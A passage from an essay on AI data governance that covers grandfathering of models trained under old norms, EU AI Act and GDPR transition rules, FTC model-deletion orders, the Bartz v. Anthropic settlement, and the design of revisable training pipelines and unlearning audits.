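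Suppose that in 2024 the company could have bought letters from patients who had specifically agreed to AI training, for €4 million more than the clinic's letters. If the company sees a 30% chance of a stricter law that would force it to spend €20 million on retraining, the clinic's letters carry an expected extra cost of €6 million, so the letters with specific consent are cheaper overall. If it expects parliament to exempt existing models or refund the retraining, that expected cost falls to zero and it chooses the clinic's letters. The expectation of protection then leads the company to train on letters without specific consent, which creates the problem parliament later has to deal with. An exemption with a known cut-off date may also encourage developers to train as much as they can before that date.

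Legal changes can also benefit developers. If public opinion relaxed and old recordings became usable for training, a company that had kept its copies would enjoy a windfall. Kaplow (2003) considers taxing such gains, alongside compensation, grandfathering and delay. Protecting developers from losses while letting them keep windfalls would encourage them to take risks with other people's data.

The argument works best when the new rule is an improvement. Firms that expect to bear every loss will also prepare for foolish laws, which wastes money, and a government that never pays for the losses it causes may change its rules carelessly. Firms also differ in how well they can bear the risk. The company can spread it over many products, but the repair firm has only one app and may not find an insurer that will cover a change in public morals.

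### What past compliance is worth

*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, by the economist Steven Shavell, gives a reason to protect some existing investments even if one cares only about total costs and benefits. Adjusting to a new rule is expensive, and the benefit is only the improvement over what compliance with the old rule had already achieved.

In the Larch example, suppose that using letters with the names left in would do €30 million of harm to patients. Removing the names, as the old rule required, reduces the harm to €12 million, and using only letters with specific consent reduces it to €2 million. The stricter rule therefore prevents €10 million more harm than the old one. Complying with it costs a new developer €4 million, which is worthwhile, but it would cost Larch €20 million. On these figures, parliament should apply the rule to new models and exempt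 Larch.

This reasoning supports only developers who complied with a rule. It is a weaker defence for a company that merely took advantage of a gap in the rules, as with the unpaid authors. It also concerns total losses, and the patients still bear the €10 million of harm that the exemption leaves in place. If the company paid them that sum and kept Larch, it would be better off than if it had to retrain, and the patients would be no worse off, at least in the respects that money can measure. An exemption with payment is therefore easier to defend than an exemption alone.

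Shavell relates the analysis to the older argument from reliance. Reliance and fair notice are both part of what lawyers mean by the rule of law, and they support giving the company time to comply, usually two or three years, but not a permanent exemption.

### Developers who could have seen it coming

Kaplow's argument and the reliance argument conflict less once we consider what a developer could have known. The Authors Guild's poll was a warning to any company that scanned books in 2024. A developer could also have foreseen the fishing community's claim by asking an archivist, since archivists had been discussing communities' authority over their records for well over a decade. A developer that goes ahead in such circumstances is taking a risk, so it may be given time to adjust, but it has no good claim to public money or a lasting exemption.

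The clinic's letters would be a different case if every ethics committee had approved the form and no published work had questioned it. Suppose the company had put the chance of a stricter law at 5%. The expected retraining cost would have been €1 million, so even a company that expected no protection would have chosen the letters over the €4 million alternative. Protecting the company afterwards would not reward carelessness, so a longer transition or a contribution to the cost seems fair. Kaplow could reply that a general policy of helping such firms would make all firms a little less careful. That is true, but the harm is modest if the help is limited to changes that hardly anyone predicted.

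Someone has to judge what was foreseeable, and almost everything looks foreseeable afterwards. Public evidence from the time, such as polls, professional guidelines and lawsuits, is a fairer test than the company's internal emails. If courts relied mainly on the emails, companies would learn not to write down their doubts, and the provenance record would lose some of its most useful entries.

The repair firm could foresee much less than the company, because it never saw the dataset. It could have asked the company to promise to cover its losses if the letters became unusable. A firm that expects to bear the risk is more likely to ask for this, which supports Kaplow's point. But a small customer can rarely negotiate the terms, and when it can't, there is a good case for making the company bear both losses.

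### The EU's rules for older AI models

The EU's AI Act gives existing models a transition period. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content, took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a measure closer to grandfathering. Providers of these older models don't have to retrain them or unlearn data in any of three situations:

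- It is impossible to do this for actions performed in the past.
- Some of the information about the training data is not available.
- Retrieving that information would place a disproportionate burden on the provider.

A provider that relies on one of these grounds must disclose and justify it in its copyright policy and its training summary. If the Act covered Larch and the company sold it in the EU before August 2025, the company could probably use this exemption, and authors could at least read its reasons.

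It is sensible to excuse developers from doing the impossible, but excusing them when information is missing is troubling because it treats a developer who threw away its records better than one who kept them. Requiring developers to disclose the gap does little to deter them from discarding records, since the disclosure may be only one sentence. It would be fairer to excuse missing records only if the developer lost them before anyone could reasonably have expected to need them.

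The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also cover no other EU law, so an author could still sue over copying, and under the data protection board's opinion a regulator could still order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model.

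### How the GDPR treated older consents

The GDPR was stricter about practices that predated it. It entered into force in May 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018, which gave organisations two years to bring existing uses of personal data into line. Under recital 171, part of the explanatory text before the articles, an organisation could continue to rely on consent given under the previous directive if the way people had given it already met the GDPR's conditions. For example, a clinic could still rely on a clear and specific form that a patient had signed in 2015, but if it had ticked the consent box for her, it had to ask again, find another legal basis or stop using her data.

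The Commission's guidelines on AI models excuse providers according to how difficult the correction would be, while the GDPR's approach depended on the quality of the original permission. The GDPR's approach is better for people whose data is in dispute, because their protection doesn't depend on how expensive the company's model is. But it is easier to apply to a database than to trained weights. A combination would make sense for Larch, which could keep the letters from patients whose consent meets the new standard and get extra time to remove the rest, but no permanent exemption.

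The UK's Human Tissue Act went further than either, with an exemption for existing collections that has no end date.

### From Cambridge Analytica to Clarifai

American regulators have dealt mainly with companies that broke rules already in force. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used an app to collect data about Facebook users and their friends, then used it to build ad-targeting tools. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that the company had deceived users. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data within ten days, along with "any algorithms or equations" that originated from it "in whole or in part". The company had not opposed the FTC's motion for a decision, so the FTC heard no arguments against the order.

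The same year, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep the algorithms it had trained on the data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected. When the FTC later made the photo app company Everalbum delete its models, Chopra welcomed the change, writing that Everalbum had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception" (World Privacy Forum, *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*).

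According to the FTC, Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. It combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its technology, which it also sold to business customers.

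The settlement gave users a limited chance to approve what the company had done. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of users' faces, except those of users who expressly consented within that time. It had to delete the face recognition models regardless. Users could each decide about the description of their own face, but the models had learned from everyone at once. The FTC commissioners voted 4–0 to finalize the settlement.

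In March 2026 the FTC settled a case against the dating site OkCupid on different terms. Contrary to its own privacy policy, OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos, with location and other data, to an outside company in which its founders had invested. The announced terms permanently bar OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but include no order to delete data or models.

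The recipient, a face recognition company called Clarifai, deleted the photos and the models anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai's founder had asked OkCupid for the data, but nobody had accused the company of wrongdoing. The FTC has no power to fine a company for this type of violation, so it imposed no fine. OkCupid, which had broken its promise to users, therefore lost very little, while Clarifai gave up its models. Clarifai had received the photos in 2014 and didn't say how long it had used the models. Deleting the models ended Clarifai's use of them but took back none of the money it may have earned from them.

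### When deleting a model is too much

The case for deleting a model is strongest when a company built it mainly from data it had no right to use. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *The Deletion Remedy* that a company usually takes data to train something with it, so an order to delete only the data leaves the company with most of what it wanted. Deleting the model also stops harm it may still be doing, such as revealing private facts, and spares courts from putting a price on lost privacy, which they find difficult and often refuse to do.

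But the FTC's wording covers any model that learned even "in part" from the data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. Shakespeare's complete works make up about 0.000009% of the text on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If training on them, or even on a single 500-word blog post, had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to delete the whole model. Traditional disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrong, so it wouldn't justify such an order. The threat of deletion alone could let anyone with a small valid claim demand a large payment.

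Wilf-Townsend compares this to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land if the mistake was honest, the intrusion is small, and removing it would be very expensive. For AI models, he proposes that judges first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is fair. Otherwise, they should consider how culpable the developer was, how much each side and the public would suffer, and whether a filter, further training or a compulsory licence fee would be enough.

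Kaminski (2025), reviewing the article for Jotwell, objects that estimating the data's value brings back the difficulty that deletion avoids. This objection is fair for the middle cases, such as a general model fine-tuned on stolen records. But a judge wouldn't need a precise estimate for Cambridge Analytica or for the blog post. How a developer builds its model also matters. If Larch had a separate expert for each source, a court could order the company to delete one expert, which would be far less likely to destroy value that came from other sources.

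The review also discusses the legal scholar Christina Lee's argument that deletion often fails to penalize the company it is aimed at. One company may collect the data, another train the model and a third build a product on it. Deleting the model can then ruin the third company and barely affect the first, much as in the Clarifai case.

Lee also distinguishes two remedies that regulators tend to treat as one. The first withdraws a model because of how the developer got the data, and the second because the model is harming people, regardless of who is to blame. The second resembles a product recall, which regulators can escalate from a warning label or minor repair to a halt in sales with refunds. It suits changes in norms much better than the first. If Larch were reproducing patients' letters in 2030, a regulator could order the company to fix or withdraw it without claiming that anyone had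 broken the rules of 2024.

### The Bartz settlement

Authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. He ruled that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and Alsup ruled that keeping those copies as a permanent library was not fair use.

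Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from the pirate libraries. It did not have to delete or retrain any model. The settlement, which Alsup preliminarily approved in September 2025, released only claims about past conduct. It gave Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors kept any claims about what its models produce.

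The remedy was for the breach that the judge had identified, the pirated copies rather than the training, so it is little guide to what developers should pay under a new norm. Larch's company got its books in the way that Alsup approved, and on his reasoning it would owe the authors nothing. Both sides negotiated the $3,000 figure knowing that American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, depending on the circumstances, so it isn't a market price for training on a book. If a legislature decided that developers must pay authors for training, it would have to base the fee on something else, such as what publishers charge in voluntary licences.

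### Which complaints money can answer

If a company can keep what it took by paying for it, the owner's right to refuse becomes a right to be paid. Someone who would have sold at that price loses little. But an author might have refused any offer because she doesn't want to help build a machine that competes with her. A compulsory fee repeats the original problem for her, because someone else has again decided what happens to her book.

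Payment is a reasonable remedy for the forum, if the money goes to something the users control. Payment can also cover a patient's actual losses, for example if she lost her job because Larch revealed her illness. But it can't make the information private again, and the company must still stop Larch from reciting her letter, whatever that costs.

The fishing community's council might accept money for the stories its elders used to tell visitors but refuse any sum for the location of the fishing ground. A lawmaker who wanted to respect that difference could let the company pay for past use of both, but require the council's agreement before the company uses either again.

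## A training pipeline that can be revised

Requiring the council's agreement before any further use achieves little if the company can't afford to stop. Suppose the company thinks about this in 2024, before it trains Larch. It doesn't know which norms will change, but it can plan its training pipeline, the steps from collecting data to releasing a model, so that acting on later changes costs less.

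### Adaptability, flexibility and robustness

Van der Weij and colleagues recommend three design strategies for technologies that may outlast the values of their time. The first is adaptability, meaning that people can alter the technology itself, as when they change an app's settings. Larch would be adaptable if the company could change its weights at a reasonable cost, for instance by deleting an expert module or repeating part of a logged training run.

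Flexibility in use means people can use the same product in different ways without altering it. A household that comes to care more about saving energy can turn down a manual thermostat, but may not be able to overrule an automatic one. Similarly, the company could keep offering Larch unchanged to pharmacists while barring advertisers from using it.

A value-robust design remains good enough if people later rank or interpret values differently. The designers write down several sets of values that might come to prevail, then look for the option with the best average score across them. Suppose the company scores two sources of medical letters from 0 to 10. The clinic's letters get 9 by the standards of 2024, 3 if consent forms have to mention AI training, and 1 if the public turns against any sale of medical records. A smaller set of letters, from patients who specifically agreed to AI training,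 gets 7, 7 and 4. The averages are 4.3 and 6, which favours the smaller set. The company should also look at each source's worst score, because an average can hide a disaster: scores of 9, 9 and 0 also average 6.

These strategies can conflict with each other and with ordinary engineering aims. Van der Weij and colleagues warn that designing a technology to work under all conditions may make it less adaptable. If the company installs Larch on thousands of customers' own machines, the service survives a failure at its data centre, but the company can no longer alter every copy. Publishing the weights gives users the most flexibility but leaves the company with the least control. Adaptability also depends on detailed records, which become a liability if people start wanting companies to keep less information about them. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives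 the example of the internet, which its designers built to store information forever, although many people would now rather be forgotten.

Value robustness is the safest choice for the medical letters, because nobody can undo the exposure of a patient's illness. Adaptability suits material that the company has good reason to think is acceptable to use, but whose status could change.

### Seven steps from intake to notice

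| Step | What the company does | Norm change it mainly prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Records where each source came from and on what terms | New specification: consent forms must meet a stricter test |
| Grouping | Keeps items with the same source and terms together | New relevance: consent starts to matter for a whole source, such as the forum |
| Logging and checkpoints | Records the training run and saves its state at intervals | New specification, when it affects part of a group |
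| Separable parts | Puts the most contestable sources in their own expert or searchable store | New value: a community gains authority over its recordings |
| Quarantine | Takes material out of use while people decide | Any kind, if the new norm may not last |
| Scheduled retraining | Trains a new model on a revised dataset at fixed intervals | New meaning or priority: privacy covers passages in every source, or paying authors outweighs cheap text |
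| Notice | Tells the makers of descendants what changed | Any kind, if others have built on Larch |

At intake, the company records the facts about a source and tries to work out who might later object to its use. Van der Weij and colleagues describe an exercise for this in which designers sketch present moral views, then imagine what controversies a technology might cause and how people might settle them. For the fishing community's recordings, the company would note that the archivists' long debate about communities' authority might end with the council having a say. That possibility alone justifies keeping the recordings in a searchable store. The company should leave out any source whose origin it can't establish, because it won't be able to apply a later norm to that source.

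The company then arranges the training order so that the most contestable groups come last, and saves a checkpoint (the full state of training) just before each group. Developers usually shuffle their data, so fixing the order this way may reduce the model's quality. If the company removes a group, it must also delete every checkpoint saved after that group, because those checkpoints carry the group's influence. Exact replay also needs the original software and hardware. X notes that the developers of PyTorch, the software used in those experiments, don't guarantee identical results across versions and machines. To repeat a 2024 run in 2030, the company would have to keep a complete working system as well as the log.

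Separate experts reduce quality somewhat and allow data to be removed only along boundaries chosen in advance, so the company should use them only for data from people who may want to withdraw. The clinic's letters are a good candidate. The books are a weaker candidate because most of their authors want payment, and the company can pay them without removing anything.

Scheduled retraining handles the changes that the separable parts can't. A society's deep values usually change slowly, but *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that the people a system affects, or what those people value, can change sooner. If the company replaces Larch every two years, it can act on most slow changes in a run it would have paid for anyway, and rely on quarantine until then. The company should publish a deadline for objections to be considered in each run.

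The company keeps a register of firms that build descendants of Larch so that it can notify them. Their contracts require them to act on each notice by a set date and pass it on to their customers. Anyone who downloaded published weights anonymously won't be on the register, so the company must also post each notice on the download page. The revised model needs a new version number, as *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* recommends for datasets whenever a file changes.

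### When preparation pays

Suppose that fully retraining Larch costs 100 units, a targeted revision costs 8, and the preparation that makes targeted revision possible costs 5. If retraining costs €20 million, as before, a revision costs €1.6 million and preparation €1 million. Let $p$ be the chance of one norm change that requires the company to act. An unprepared company expects to spend $100p$, and a prepared one $5 + 8p$. Preparation pays when

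$$5 + 8p < 100p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{5}{92} \approx 5.4\%$$

Other plausible assumptions make preparation less attractive.

| Assumption | Chance of a change above which preparation pays |
|---|---|
| The figures above | 5/92, or 5.4% |
| Only half of possible changes follow the company's boundaries, and the rest require full retraining | 5/46, or 10.9% |
| Separate training also lowers quality, which costs 10 units over the model's life | 15/92, or 16.3% |
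| Both of these problems | 15/46, or 32.6% |
| A successor is due soon, and bringing it forward costs only 20 units | 5/12, or 41.7% |

If bringing the successor forward costs 13 units or less, preparation has no net benefit even when a change is certain. This is a good reason not to build elaborate machinery into a model that will run for only a year.

Preparation has the advantage when several changes each need an immediate response. With three changes, the prepared company spends 29 units and the unprepared one 300. But if the unprepared company can wait and handle them all in one retraining, it spends only 100. A prepared company that handles each change separately would then spend more from the twelfth change onward, when its total reaches 101.

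All these figures assume somebody will make the company retrain. Suppose an unprepared company has only a one in five chance of having to retrain, perhaps because it can say its records are missing. It then expects to spend $20p$. If a prepared company would always make the revision, the threshold rises to 41.7% here too. When the unprepared company doesn't retrain, the patients are worse off because it goes on using their letters.

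### A procedure for deciding to act

The company also needs a way to decide which changes call for a revision. Researchers have worked out similar procedures for withdrawing datasets. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) covers risks, appeals, timelines and what happens after withdrawal. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) adds that the framework usually limits later access to research, legal or historical purposes, which resembles quarantine.

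*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Because a company has little incentive to retire a flawed test on which its model does well, the paper would let government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups start the process, with an independent review board and a right of appeal. Retiring a test is easier than revising a model, because developers can run a different test. But Larch's company has the same conflict of interest, so it shouldn't be the only judge of objections to its data.

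For Larch, the procedure could work like this:

1. Anyone whose material is in the dataset can object. So can a body that represents them, a regulator, an employee, or a firm that builds on Larch. A named person at the company must reply within 30 days.
2. If the objection identifies the material and gives a plausible reason, the company quarantines it. It may ask to continue a use that protects people's safety, such as checking drug combinations.
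3. An independent panel hears the people with a claim to the material, the company, the makers of descendants, and users who depend on the model.
4. The panel publishes its reasons, a precise description of the forget set, the action required and a deadline. It can order a partial remedy, such as removing only the letters from patients who never received the leaflet.
5. Either side can appeal to different panel members. The company doesn't destroy anything until the appeal ends.
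6. An outside auditor checks that the company has complied, and the panel reviews its decision after two years.

A patient who withdraws her consent doesn't have to prove that society agrees with her. The panel needs evidence of a norm change only when an objection also covers other people, such as every patient who signed the same form. Repeated surveys, new professional guidelines and deliberate opt-outs would count as evidence, but platform defaults would count for little. The panel should also look for changes that nobody has complained about yet, in line with *Value Change Sensitive Design*, which calls for monitoring values throughout a technology's life.

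Evidence that opinion has changed doesn't show whether the new opinion is right. Van de Poel distinguishes social acceptance of a technology from its moral acceptability, using the contraceptive pill as an example. People can accept a historical explanation of how the pill helped to loosen sexual morality in the Netherlands and still disagree about whether the change was good. The panel should therefore ask what new information or experience led to a new norm. Patients who have learned that Larch can reveal their illnesses have a good reason to object. If an objection rests on a false rumour, the company should correct the rumour first.

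The harder an action is for the company to undo, the more evidence the panel should need. A plausible complaint is enough to quarantine material for a few weeks. Retraining without the material should require a norm that has lasted through, say, two annual surveys, or a strong reason from the people affected. Destroying the last copy should require the clear wish of those with the closest claim to it.

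Finding the material can also be difficult, because a patient may not know what Larch has learned about her. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a test that queries a model about a person in several phrasings and measures whether it assigns a higher probability to the true fact than to false alternatives. In tests covering 200 people and 15 models, memorisation increased with the size of the model and the person's presence on the web. A positive result would support a patient's objection, but a negative one wouldn't show that the company never used her letter, since she may be too obscure for the model to have memorised much about her.

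If the material is in a searchable store, the panel's order must also cover rewordings of it, because Raeesi and Roed found that rewordings can keep a deleted fact available.

### Auditing a company that would rather not comply

Removal usually makes a model slightly worse, so a company may be tempted to do it badly. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, used game theory to work out how a company and an auditor would behave if each pursued its own interests. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by the $\varepsilon$ from the definition of approximate unlearning. A lower $\varepsilon$ means more thorough removal but a less accurate model. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, and pays for each. In the model, one test misses leftover influence with a probability of about $e^{-\varepsilon}$, so the chance that at least one of $m$ tests detects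 it is

$$1 - e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

A single failed test leads to a fine and an order to unlearn properly.

Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test, and the auditor wants to maximize fines minus testing costs. When $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the auditor does best with about seven tests, which have a 75% chance of catching the company. When the company unlearns less thoroughly and $\varepsilon = 1$, three tests give a 95% chance of catching it.

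This leads to what Lin and colleagues call the unlearning audit paradox. As people ask for more data to be deleted, unlearning lowers the model's accuracy more, so the company does it less thoroughly. The remaining traces of the data then become easier to detect, and if fines and deletion volumes are both high, the auditor can save money by testing less. But patients are less protected then, so the result is a poor argument for cutting audits.

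Lin and colleagues also found that an auditor gets a higher payoff, counting both compliance and income from fines, by announcing the number of tests in advance than by keeping it secret. An auditor that gives enough weight to income will announce fewer tests, and the company will respond by unlearning less thoroughly. Raising the fine improved compliance sharply at first and then hardly at all. These findings suggest that a regulator shouldn't depend on fines for its budget and gains little from raising them beyond a certain point.

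The numbers aren't a guide for Larch. The simulations used a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights, trained on 1,000 images. The analysis assumes that the auditor has the best possible test and that repeated tests make independent errors, although Lin and colleagues accept that tests on the same model may share errors. It also assumes that the company is fined for any leftover influence the tests detect. In the simulations, a company that failed an audit had to reach $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but a company already at that level would still have failed at least one of seven tests about half the time. A real law would therefore need to tolerate a stated amount of leftover influence.

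A logged pipeline removes much of this guesswork, because an auditor can replay part of the training run. Statistical tests are still useful when a company has no log or uses approximate unlearning.

Audits also have to lead to consequences. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. A company that expects those odds and cares only about money has little reason to prepare, whatever the break-even calculation shows.

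### Careless collection

One objection to revisability is that a company that can delete data later has less reason to ask permission first. The invented figures from the earlier example support this. Letters with specific consent cost €4 million more than the clinic's, but they were still the cheaper choice because the clinic's letters carried a 30% chance of a €20 million retraining, an expected cost of €6 million. A prepared company expects to spend only €1 million on preparation plus 30% of €1.6 million on revision, or €1.48 million in all, so it saves money by taking the clinic's letters.

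Lawmakers can correct this by charging the company for past use as well as ordering removal. If it also had to pay the patients €8.4 million when the norm changed, the two choices would cost the same. This would be fair where the company could see the change coming, and a 30% chance is plenty of warning. Regulators should also reject a promise of later deletion in place of consent, because deletion can't restore the choice patients lost.

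### Stability

Frequent revisions could make Larch unreliable. A pharmacist who has learned which of its warnings to trust doesn't want it to behave differently every month. The company can limit the disruption by combining revisions into scheduled releases, testing each release on important tasks, and briefly keeping the old version available unless that version exposes someone's private information.

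A model that never changes has costs as well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and then influence them in return. An assistant that updates slowly keeps pulling its user back towards the user's older values. Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed $v$ and everyone's values move together. If people learn from experience at rate $k$, the assistant pulls with strength $\alpha$, and it updates at rate $\lambda$, the equations imply that people's values lag behind their circumstances by

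$$\frac{v}{k}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the lag is three times what it would be without the assistant. If the assistant updates five times as fast, that factor falls to 1.4.

The model is about assistants that adapt to their users, not about training data, and it assumes that some values fit current circumstances best. It still counters the idea that leaving a system alone is neutral. It also gives the panel a reason not to treat heavy use of Larch as approval, because in the model people keep using an assistant that matches their values even when those values are outdated.

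### Pressure from governments and loud groups

Tolerating a norm change means being able to act on it without unreasonable expense or effort. It doesn't require the company to follow every shift in opinion, which would be a bad policy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting some social processes can be morally necessary. If the public turned against a minority and saw nothing wrong with using its medical records without consent, the company should keep its protections for those records in place.

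Loud groups are the easier problem, because the panel can weigh objections by the objectors' connection to the material and the quality of their reasons instead of counting signatures. Ten thousand identical emails from people whose work isn't in Larch would then count as one argument, while the fishing community's council could succeed without any public support.

Governments are harder to resist. If a model had a separate expert for news, a government could order the company to delete it because it contained reports of a massacre. The procedure should therefore accept complaints only from people with a claim to the material, or someone acting for them, and only about how the company obtained or uses it. It should reject complaints that the model's answers are unwelcome. An independent archive in another country could keep a restricted copy of a deleted news expert. These measures would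 not stop a government that controls the company. Such a government can already censor the model by demanding filters or a replacement, so separable parts only make censorship somewhat easier.

### Smaller developers

Large companies can afford all seven steps, but a small one may need help with even the first few. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers across 12 European countries in the summer of 2024. Most knew about ways to protect privacy in AI systems, but few had adopted any beyond basic methods such as anonymisation. They felt unprepared for future privacy risks, partly because they couldn't predict what users would do and the rules were unclear. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical. Still, developers who haven't adopted protections they know about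 are unlikely to prepare for norms they can't yet predict unless they are required or helped to.

The steps differ in cost. Any firm can keep the consent forms, group its data by source, log the order of training and maintain a list of its business customers. Storing many checkpoints and training separate experts are much more expensive. A fair rule would require every developer to take the cheap steps, and would require the expensive ones only of developers whose models are very widely used or trained on highly contestable data. Public bodies could also provide shared software for the records and storage for the checkpoints. If the law required every developer to train separate experts, it would protect the largest companies, which hold most of the contested data, from competition.
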